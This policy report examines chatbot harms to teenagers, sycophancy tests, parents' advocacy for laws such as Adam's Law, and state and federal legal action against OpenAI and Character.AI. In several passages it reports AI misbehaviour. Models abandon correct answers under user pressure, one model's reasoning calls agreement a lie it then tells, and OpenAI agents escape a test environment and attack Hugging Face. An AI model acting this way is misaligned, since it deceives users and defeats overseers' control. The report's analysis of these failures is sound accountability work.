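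| Model | False facts, within 5 replies | False facts, within 25 | Stereotypes, within 5 | Stereotypes, within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The false-fact figures include the 2% to 8% of questions that a model got wrong from the start. Emotional appeals weakened the models more than other tactics did, which is worrying for a product that people use when they are upset.

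However, these percentages can only go up as a conversation gets longer, because a model that has given in stays in the count. GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on 45 of the 100 false facts in its first ten replies and on 20 more in the next fifteen. So the experiment shows that a long conversation gives a model more chances to fail, but not that the model gets weaker with every reply, which is closer to what OpenAI described. For a heavy user the result may be much the same. The Raines' lawyers allege that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, and at that rate even a small chance of a bad reply to each message makes at least one nearly certain.

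### The October 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI has since reported large improvements. In October 2025 it said the updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable even in long and difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about dangerous conversations.

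Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in total. Three child psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a referral to help. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* gives these results for accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch:

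- ChatGPT mentioned some source of help, such as a hotline or a doctor, in 77% of its replies to those prompts before and 74% after.
- It named a crisis hotline in 33% before and 23% after. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the figure fell from 88% to 77%.
- It encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult in 87% before and 94% after.
- Nearly all its replies had included a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. After the launch only 13% did.

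The testers also opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as teenagers in crisis for a few minutes to an hour. None of these parents' accounts received an alert. Accounts that the testers had used for weeks produced four alerts in all, one of them three days after the first serious message. On accounts registered to 19-year-olds, the testers told ChatGPT they were 13. It acknowledged this in its replies but never switched on the teenage protections.

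ChatGPT refused sexual role-play and generally did not provide methods of self-harm, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound. The institute still rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

OpenAI objected that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*. OpenAI had told the institute that alerts start working about three hours after a parent and child link their accounts. The institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. None produced an alert, so the objection explains only part of the failure. It also doesn't apply to the missing hotlines or to the accounts of supposed 19-year-olds.

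The test has weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teenage settings may not have caused every decline. The institute did not measure how often its raters agreed. It also has reasons both to favor and to criticize OpenAI, since the OpenAI Foundation helps fund it and Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, whose requirements the institute says ChatGPT would fail.

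OpenAI mentioned the three-hour delay in its help pages only after the institute showed it a draft of the report. Until then, a parent who linked an account in an emergency had no way to know that the alerts were not yet working. Though small, this may be the most useful finding for the argument about trust.

### Choices of design and failures of control

Soares and the Raines' lawyers use Adam Raine's death to make nearly opposite points. Soares says that OpenAI did not want what happened and could not prevent it. The lawyers call it the predictable result of "deliberate design choices", such as a memory that stores personal details, humanlike language and flattery. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology design, sides with the lawyers. Its policy director, Camille Carlton, called Adam's death "the inevitable outcome of an industry focused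 on market dominance" in a statement published by Tech Justice Law (2025). If the product worked as its designers intended, the case is poor evidence that AI is hard to control.

Meta's chatbot rules are the clearest example of a company choosing to allow harmful behavior. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document permitted the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said the passages were a mistake and contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Better research into controlling AI would not have helped, because a chatbot that flirted with a child under those rules was doing what Meta allowed.

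The sycophancy update was only partly deliberate. OpenAI chose to reward what users liked but did not choose everything the model learned from it. Much of the trouble with chatbots probably arises in the same way, when a commercial decision has effects the company did not expect. Liability and bans on certain features can change what companies choose, while unexpected effects call for better testing and perhaps slower releases.

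Both kinds of failure are reasons to trust a company less, but they are not equally good evidence about frontier risk. A company can profit from a teenager's attachment to a chatbot, at least for a while, but no company profits from helping someone make a biological weapon, which would also endanger its executives. So Meta's rules are weak evidence of how carefully Meta would guard against such a weapon.

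Pressure to release quickly, which Doug Fiefia blamed when he presented Utah's HB 286, is a better link. The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch it a day before a Google event, and that the team responsible for catastrophic risks later admitted its work had been "squeezed". The allegation relies on press reports and remarks by staff, and OpenAI disputes the case as a whole. If the allegation is true, the fourth step of the argument does not depend on an analogy between self-harm and weapons.

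### Causation and base rates

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which comes to about 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder. The estimate measures how many people bring such thoughts to ChatGPT, not how many people it has harmed.

A large enough product will have many users who die by suicide even if it has no effect on them. The World Health Organization counts about 727,000 suicides a year, roughly 9 for every 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025 had died by suicide at that rate, there would have been about 1,400 deaths a week. Its users are not representative of the world's population, so the true figure may be quite different, but a list of deaths cannot by itself show that chatbots made suicide more common.

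Individual cases can provide more evidence, because the transcripts show what the chatbot wrote. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but it may still have contributed, since a chatbot can make an existing illness worse. A lawsuit from October 2026 raises the possibility that a chatbot can also harm a teenager who was not already ill, though so far this rests on the family's account. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, say that he had no history of mental health problems before months of conversations about philosophy in which ChatGPT reinforced dark ideas about life and death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

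Research has mostly tested chatbots rather than followed the teenagers who use them. A RAND Corporation study, which Fortune (2025) reported on the day the Raines sued, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were inconsistent in answering questions about suicide, other than the most extreme ones. Clark, a doctor at Boston University, studied whether therapy and companion chatbots would endorse harmful ideas. These studies show what chatbots write, but finding out whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide would require comparing, over time, teenagers who use them heavily with similar teenagers who don't. Some users say that chatbots have helped them, and a good study would have to include them too.

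The argument about control needs less proof than a wrongful-death suit, because a safeguard that should have brought in a human being and didn't has failed even if the teenager would have died anyway. But a handful of cases cannot show how often safeguards fail. A 1% failure rate among the people in OpenAI's estimate would affect 12,000 people a week, and the company could still truthfully call its safeguards 99% reliable.

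### From a failed filter to an escaping agent

A chatbot that keeps a despairing teenager talking is not trying to escape its developer. Sycophancy is excessive compliance with the user, whereas an AI agent that escapes has to defy someone. It also needs skills that a companion chatbot may lack, such as breaking into computer systems and hiding what it does. The 377 flagged messages are even weaker evidence about escape because, by the family's account, the software flagged the messages but OpenAI had not arranged for the flags to trigger any action, which is a serious but ordinary failure by a company.

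The teenage cases are better evidence about misuse. A person who wants help with a weapon can also keep a conversation going for hours, change the subject, and appeal to the model's sympathy. If the model's refusals weaken with a teenager, they may weaken here too. OpenAI could reply that it tests much harder for these dangers. In May 2025 its safety tests for weapons and cyberattacks could block a launch, while nobody had a test for sycophancy. That is a fair reply about known dangers, but not about those nobody has thought to test for. Preventing misuse also requires a higher standard, because a filter that fails once in a thousand attempts might help many people in crisis and still be useless against a determined group that needs to succeed only once.

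Some of the evidence about sycophancy bears on loss of control. Tang and colleagues examined models whose written reasoning they could read, and found that the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the replies in which the models gave in. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning called agreeing with the user a lie, but its reply agreed anyway. A model that gives an answer its own reasoning marks as false, apparently because training rewarded it for pleasing people, somewhat resembles a model that misleads its developer. Tests before release can miss such behaviour. OpenAI has acknowledged that its tests failed to catch unwanted behaviour in an internal model built to work alone for long periods. That case and the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their limits are more direct evidence about control than any conversation with a teenager.

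Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended releasing models and learning from the results as the way to make AI safe. According to the Raine family's complaint, Altman told a TED audience on the day Adam Raine died that this meant getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". The approach let OpenAI withdraw the sycophantic update within days. But it works only while the company can still withdraw the model, and OpenAI could not do that if the model had copied itself beyond the company's reach.

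## Parents who lost children as public advocates

Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified in the Senate on 16 September 2025. He repeated Altman's remark about getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low" and asked, "low stakes for who?" Megan Garcia and a mother from East Texas who used the name Jane Doe also testified under oath that day. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing the first major one by American lawmakers on chatbot safety. By then, Garcia had been campaigning for eleven months and the Raines for three weeks.

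### From chat logs to a hearing

Chatbot companies store conversations, so parents can often read what their child wrote and what the chatbot replied. The Raines searched Adam's phone for signs of cyberbullying and found months of exchanges with ChatGPT. A lawsuit puts such exchanges into a public document that reporters can quote, and gives lawyers a reason to analyse them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Raine told senators that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching* still repeated a version of the figure in November 2026. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because replies recommending a suicide hotline would presumably count as mentions.

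Some families never have a public case for reporters to follow because their disputes go to private arbitration. Doe testified that Character.AI's maker held her son to a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15, which required arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100. Garcia's case was in open court, but she had not seen what her son wrote in his last minutes because the company claimed the messages as trade secrets. Her lawyers had read them.

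The Tech Justice Law Project represented Garcia together with the Social Media Victims Law Center and also co-filed the Raines' complaint. It announced Garcia's suit in *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, which included a photograph of her with her son. Within days she spoke to CNN, Fortune reported. When a judge let most of her claims proceed, the Center for Humane Technology issued a joint statement with her lawyer.

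At the hearing, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media testified straight after Raine and made the general case, presenting tests of Meta's chatbot and a survey in which three in four teenagers had used AI companions. Senator Josh Hawley, the chairman, read aloud from posters the messages Doe's son had received. National coverage followed that week, including an NPR report published by The Public's Radio, *Their teenage sons died by suicide. Now they are sounding an alarm*.

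The lawyers also helped with the written answers that senators ask for after a hearing, and Garcia's two lawyers signed hers. Garcia (2025) and Doe (2025) both object, in the same words, that companies "push the responsibility for childproofing their products onto parents". Garcia's answers include the statement "I am not an expert. I am a parent." close to a citation of Google's methods for measuring user engagement. What the parents said aloud is a better guide to their own views than these written answers, although lawyers routinely draft for clients in litigation and Garcia is a lawyer herself.

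### Megan Garcia, from Florida to Sacramento

Garcia lives in Florida, but her first legislative campaign was in California, for a bill on companion chatbots, SB 243. Steve Padilla, the Democratic state senator carrying the bill, held a press conference with her in 2025, and she testified for it at several hearings. It passed the Senate 33–3 and the Assembly 59–1, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*.

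In late June 2025 she wrote to Congress that the proposed freeze on state AI laws would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Days later the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze, but her letter was one of many pressures. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that most Republican governors had also objected. Senator Ted Cruz, who had promoted the freeze, said that a compromise exempting child protection laws would have "passed easily" if Senator Marsha Blackburn had not abandoned it.

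When Newsom signed SB 243 that October, Garcia said a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. That overstated the law, which requires companies to have a procedure for such conversations and to refer users to crisis services. The law also fell short of her request in Washington a month earlier to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. In April 2026, after settling her lawsuit, she attended the Senate Judiciary Committee's vote on the GUARD Act, a bill closer to that demand.

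### The Raines and Adam's Law

Matthew and Maria Raine supported California's AB 1064, the stricter bill that Common Sense Media sponsored. In a letter to Newsom, quoted in Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids’ Online Safety* (2025), they wrote that their family should have been helping Adam get his driving licence. Newsom vetoed the bill a week later, on the day he signed SB 243.

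Common Sense Media promised to try again, and the Raines kept campaigning. In 2026 Senator Steve Padilla, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks combined their efforts in SB 1119, which they named Adam's Law. According to *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office, the three worked "side by side with families" and built on the vetoed bill. The Senate passed Adam's Law 39–0 and the Assembly passed it 64–4.

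Maria Raine brought a photograph of her son Adam to the signing on 10 September 2026. She said he had been an early adopter and that many parents "did not understand the dangers back then". The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which the Raines had sued over Adam's death, publicly supported the law that day. A law that carries a dead child's name is hard for a company to oppose. The name also lends the parents' moral authority to whatever text legislators agree on, and Wicks said this text had taken months of negotiation with "stakeholders".

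### What the parents ask for

Senator Katie Britt asked each witness at the hearing for the one thing that would make a difference. Doe wanted companies to test products and build in safeguards before release. Garcia wanted age verification to keep minors off chatbots, and she wanted the companies to publish their own research. Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said he didn't want a 20-year-old spoken to the way his son had been either. All three wanted families to be able to go to court, and Garcia and Raine told Senator Amy Klobuchar that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI.

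Raine and Garcia differ on what a chatbot should do when a teenager mentions suicide. Raine (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, wrote that minors and ChatGPT should not have such conversations, "period". Garcia concedes that ending a conversation abruptly could make a person in crisis feel worse. She wants the company to contact rescue services, and the parents if they have linked their account to their child's. She also wants companies to recall defective chatbots, as carmakers recall cars.

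None of the three raised frontier risk. Raine came closest when he complained that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into a week and said that such powerful systems need "some sense of morality built into them". Doe said she was not against AI. Maria Raine likewise spoke about companion chatbots at the signing of Adam's Law. In its coverage, the Los Angeles Times added that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic that week with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

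The parents and their lawyers, unlike Nate Soares, argue that companies can control their chatbots. Raine told senators that ChatGPT refuses to discuss some politically sensitive topics, so OpenAI could have blocked the conversations that led to his son's death. Garcia made the same argument in her answers, citing limits on material that might breach copyright. AI safety groups can fairly cite the parents on testing and trust, but not to support the claim that AI is uncontrollable.

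Poornima Ramarao became involved in AI policy after the death of her son, Suchir Balaji, a 26-year-old former OpenAI researcher who had publicly accused the company of breaking copyright law. He died in November 2024. The medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. Ramarao later filed a California ballot measure about AI, which did not need a legislator to sponsor it but did need several hundred thousand signatures. Her son's story concerns a company's treatment of its critics, so it is more closely related to the whistleblower protections that AI safety groups want than to any chatbot bill.

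### Parents' groups

Most organised bereaved parents first campaigned about social media. Bereaved families founded ParentsSOS, which has lobbied for the Kids Online Safety Act for years. Parents RISE!, a newer group, led the 153 parents who joined the Raines in writing to Newsom. More than 400 parents wrote to the Judiciary Committee before it unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the big technology companies.

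Many of these parents lost children to harms that had nothing to do with chatbots. In Michigan, Charay Gadd's daughter London had seen material about suicide on social media before her death in 2024, and Gadd now speaks in support of a legislative package that covers both addictive feeds and chatbots. Denver7's *Colorado families and lawmakers demand state action to protect kids* reports that Matt Riviere is campaigning for a social media bill after his two sons died from counterfeit pills bought through Snapchat. Chatbot campaigners inherited an experienced movement and its preference for duties of care and lawsuits.

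### Whether testimony changed outcomes

Some legislators say that parents' testimony has influenced Congress. Senator Dick Durbin recalled that the Judiciary Committee had voted unanimously on children's online safety a few years earlier because "real people" came and told their families' stories. Two days after the 2025 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley cited the parents' testimony in letters demanding documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Parents also influence other parents to act, and Doe said that Garcia's example gave her the courage to sue.

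Bereaved parents' effect on votes is harder to judge. They campaigned for both SB 243 and AB 1064, and both passed the Legislature, but Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed the stricter AB 1064. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reports that TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked him for the veto and said AB 1064 threatened students' access to learning tools and crisis services. The parents probably helped get both bills to his desk, but they could not decide how strong the surviving law would be. In Michigan, WVPE's *Supporters push for Michigan bills to restrict 'addictive' social media feeds* (2026) reports that, despite Gadd's testimony, the Republican-controlled House had not voted by mid-October 2026 on bills that the Democratic Senate passed in April. Congress has yet to pass a chatbot law.

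Candace Lightner's campaign, the best known by a bereaved parent, moved faster. She founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. In 1984 Congress threatened to cut highway funding to states that did not raise the drinking age to 21. Lightner had two advantages that Garcia and the Raines lack. Police could measure the alcohol in a driver's blood, which made the deaths easier to attribute and count, and the new drinking age mostly affected young drinkers, who had no lobby.

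The social media campaign is a closer but discouraging comparison. Maurine Molak's son died in 2016, and Tammy Rodriguez, from Connecticut, has campaigned since her 11-year-old daughter Selena died in 2021. According to Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026), the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act overwhelmingly in 2024, but Senator Rand Paul blocked the reintroduced bill on 30 September 2026 by objecting when Senator Richard Blumenthal sought unanimous consent. Rodriguez saw more progress in August, when Meta settled with the states over harm to children and agreed to change its products.

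Trump's attention has not been enough to get these parents the legislation they want. *The grieving parents counting on Trump* (Mui, Bordelon and colleagues) describes his meeting with six families, including Molak's, at Mar-a-Lago on 1 March 2026. Afterwards, Trump secured the extradition from Nigeria of a man accused of sexually extorting one of the children, and pressed the Speaker of the House to pass online safety legislation. The House passed a package in June, but without the duty of care. *San Antonio mother urges Congress to strengthen Kids Online Safety Act* (Cook, 2026) reports that Molak was still urging Congress to strengthen the package in August.

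### Objections and replies

Laws named after a single child are open to the objection that legislators are making policy from rare cases. Garcia told the Senate that her son's was "not a rare or isolated case", and Torney called the known deaths the tip of an iceberg. PerezUribe Guinassi reports that an advocate for the Young People's Alliance had counted more than 25 deaths linked to chatbots by November 2026. None of this establishes how common the harm is. Torney's survey measured chatbot use, not harm, and parents who contact Garcia do so because something went wrong. Garcia gives a better reply in her written answers, where she compares the parents to families whose children died because a carmaker left out the emergency brakes. People don't ask how many crashes there were before requiring brakes. But brakes are little burden to drivers, whereas a ban on chatbots could take something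 useful from teenagers who are not at risk. No witness at the hearing spoke for those teenagers. Hawley said he had invited the companies, and none came.

Advocacy is also hard on the families. In October 2025 OpenAI's lawyers asked the Raines for information about the guests, photographs and videos from Adam's funeral. ParentsSOS called the request "heartless" in a letter to Altman, according to Fairplay's *Survivor Parents Skewer OpenAI CEO for Harassing Family of Dead Teen* (2025). Doe said that Character.AI's maker had made her son give a deposition from a mental health institution, against the advice of the staff treating him. Rodriguez was stepping back from public advocacy when the Connecticut attorney general's office asked her to attend the Meta announcement. The parents generally say that the choice was theirs. Doe came forward because she "felt compelled to help other parents",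 and Garcia said that her son's story "can mean something".

That reply is convincing for the parents, but less so for their children. Nobody can ask Adam Raine whether he would have wanted strangers to read his messages. Doe's son was alive and in residential treatment when Hawley read aloud his conversations about self-harm and his parents. Hawley declined to read the sexually explicit messages, and the mother's pseudonym gives her son some protection. Legislators could protect such children better by hearing the most intimate evidence in private.

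Organisations with other aims have reasons to put grieving parents forward. Lynn Shaw, an anti-exploitation campaigner who used family connections to arrange the Mar-a-Lago meeting, chose only families who supported Trump because she thought he would be more receptive to them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI. AI safety groups could therefore easily be tempted to have sympathetic parents speak for them.

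So far there is little sign that AI safety groups have scripted the parents. The lawyers who drafted Garcia's answers could have added a warning about superintelligence but did not, and Garcia had sued before most of the joint campaigns began. Parents and AI safety groups share an opponent and a belief that companies should have to test their products before release. The greater risk is that others will draw unsupported conclusions from the testimony, for example by presenting a vote for Adam's Law as public support for limits on frontier AI, which the Raines have not asked for.

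## Attorneys general, the FTC and lawsuits by families

A chatbot bill can pass the legislature and still be vetoed, as California's AB 1064 was, but a state attorney general can sue without waiting for a new law. Every state already forbids businesses to deceive their customers, and courts already hold manufacturers responsible for defective products. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, note that the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 "did not wait for federal artificial intelligence rules". Officials can also compel a company to hand over internal documents, which parents and researchers cannot do unless they sue.

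### What a plaintiff has to prove

Attorneys general bringing deception cases have an easier task than the parents whose cases they cite, because they don't have to show that a chatbot killed anybody. A state usually has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, such as whether a chatbot is suitable for a 13-year-old. A family suing over a death has to show that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused the death.

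But deception law punishes broken promises, so a company that promised nothing about safety would be harder to sue, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. Laws like SB 53 partly remedy this, because a developer that must publish a safety plan makes claims that officials can compare with its conduct.

A case often starts with a family's complaint, a journalist's report or an advocacy group's tests. Officials may then send the company a public letter, demand its documents, sue over what they find, and settle before a verdict. Character.AI went through the early stages quickly. Illinois and several other states began investigating it after Megan Garcia's 2024 lawsuit and found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

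### The letters of 2025

On 25 August 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General sent the chief executives of the leading AI companies a letter from 44 attorneys general, led by two Republicans and two Democrats. Reporters had recently found chatbots holding sexually suggestive conversations with minors. The attorneys general urged the companies to take the care that a parent would, but they proposed no enforcement action and mainly warned that the states were watching.

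In the next letter, sent on 10 December, 42 attorneys general asked for more. They wrote to 13 companies, from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI to makers of companion chatbots such as Character Technologies, Nomi AI and Chai AI. The officials wanted robust safety testing, recall procedures and clear consumer warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Each company had until 16 January 2026 to commit to changes. Three of the five tragedies that the office listed from the letter involved adults, so the demands already reached beyond child safety. William Tong of Connecticut said he expected attorneys general to defend the states' right to regulate AI as well, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys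 General* (2025).

The attorneys general asked the companies to reply in meetings, so the companies' actions are better public evidence of their answer than anything they wrote. Character.AI had already barred American users under 18 from open-ended chats, which amounted to a partial recall. In January OpenAI introduced software that estimates a user's age and applies extra safeguards to suspected minors, according to AFP's *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'* (2026). But OpenAI had announced that plan months before the letter, so the letter deserves little credit for it.

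Kentucky, which had signed both letters, sued Character.AI's maker on 8 January, before the deadline. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) reports that the company said it was disappointed by the suit and had been "in regular communication for months" with the attorney general's office. Six days after the suit, a bipartisan task force of attorneys general on AI safeguards held its first meeting, according to The State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves To Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*.

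### The state lawsuits

| State | Filed in 2026 | Defendant | Main claims | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 8 January | Character Technologies and its founders | Deception; misuse of children's data | Company filed for bankruptcy in October |
| Pennsylvania | May | Character Technologies | Chatbots posed as doctors | Company filed for bankruptcy in October |
| Florida | 1 June | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deception; negligence; defective product | Pending in October |
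| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October | OpenAI | Deception; public nuisance | Newly filed, in eight state courts |
| California | 16 November | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | Unfair competition; public nuisance | Newly filed, no ruling |
| Oregon | 17 November | Six OpenAI entities | Deception; negligence; unjust enrichment; public nuisance | Newly filed |

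Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Gold (2026), in *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children*, reports that Attorney General James Uthmeier also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Uthmeier relied partly on tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that posed as a teenager in conversations with ChatGPT. He also cited a Drexel University study of teenagers who use Character.AI, but this is weak evidence against OpenAI because a competitor makes that product.

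Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield cited an advocacy group's test in his suit against OpenAI within six weeks of the test's publication on 7 October. The test, by Common Sense Media, found that ChatGPT for Teens often named no source of help when a user needed one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). Rayfield is asking for at least $2.035 billion, a figure based on how many Oregon children use ChatGPT or have access to it. OpenAI will presumably object that having access to ChatGPT doesn't mean a child was harmed. Rayfield said that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

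The eight suits of 14 October have the same lawyers and share long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. The suits mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, above all to children. They also cover AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps. Kansas describes agents that hacked other companies and lied to their users, and Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of agents.

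The Future of Life Institute would welcome some of the remedies. The states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Arkansas asks for a halt to testing advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. These remedies go far beyond what SB 53 requires of developers.

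The states will have trouble getting these orders. A court that finds deception normally orders the company to stop deceiving people, and OpenAI could comply by changing its claims while continuing its research. Public nuisance is more promising because it covers conduct that endangers a community, and a court can order that conduct to stop. But some judges refuse to extend it to commercial products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products.

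California's suit against OpenAI concerns the company's AI agents, which escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the state's complaint, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blamed a company culture that puts growth before safety. Lawyers for bereaved parents make a similar argument about chatbots. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California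 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bonta used much the same law as the states that sued over children. An incident like the Hugging Face attack allowed him to act on frontier risk directly, without needing a teenager's death to support the case.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It used section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked how the companies test chatbots for harm to children, make money from users' engagement, approve characters, inform parents and handle personal information.

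Such studies are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings nearly four years later, in September 2024.

In October 2026 the FTC served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it uses to investigate possible violations of the law. It wanted documents on the companies' safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned advocacy page that grades OpenAI's conduct. Anthropic had not been among the seven companies in 2025. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

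The subject had widened from children's use of companion chatbots to the safety of AI companies' products and practices. The inquiry about children may have made the FTC more familiar with the industry, but the Hugging Face attack is a more likely reason for the wider inquiry. The FTC's authority is also poorly suited to some frontier risks. It can investigate whether Anthropic or OpenAI misled customers about safety, but it has no clear power to judge whether a model is too dangerous to build.

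### The families' cases

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's replies are speech, like dialogue in a film or video game, and that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive them. If a court accepted this argument, the company could defeat much of the case before anybody examined its safeguards.

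Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design, such as its lack of age checks, and not the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia's claims against Google went ahead too.

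Campaigners can make only limited use of the ruling, because it was one trial judge's preliminary view and does not bind other courts. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and those of families in other states, including Colorado, Texas and New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). So no jury heard Garcia's case, and no appeal court considered whether chatbots' output is protected speech. Companies can still raise the free-speech defence against suits by other families and against any state law that restricts what chatbots may write.

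The Raines sued OpenAI in a California state court, where OpenAI doesn't need a constitutional argument if it can win on causation. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and has also argued that he broke its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. That second argument looks weak given Oregon's complaint, in which Rayfield alleges that, until August 2026, any child over 13 could open an account with a phone number or email address, and that OpenAI did not check whether a parent had agreed. In May 2026 Nhando still described the case as competing allegations, with no finding on either side.

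Many other families have now sued OpenAI, as the Raines did. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had filed a dozen complaints against the company in California's courts before adding four more on 14 October 2026. Many of the earlier complaints are now part of a single coordinated proceeding, so families can share evidence and avoid arguing the same legal points before different judges. Coordination also makes it easier for OpenAI to settle many cases at once, as Character.AI and Google did, and a settlement would again leave the question of causation open.

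### The review of OpenAI's restructuring

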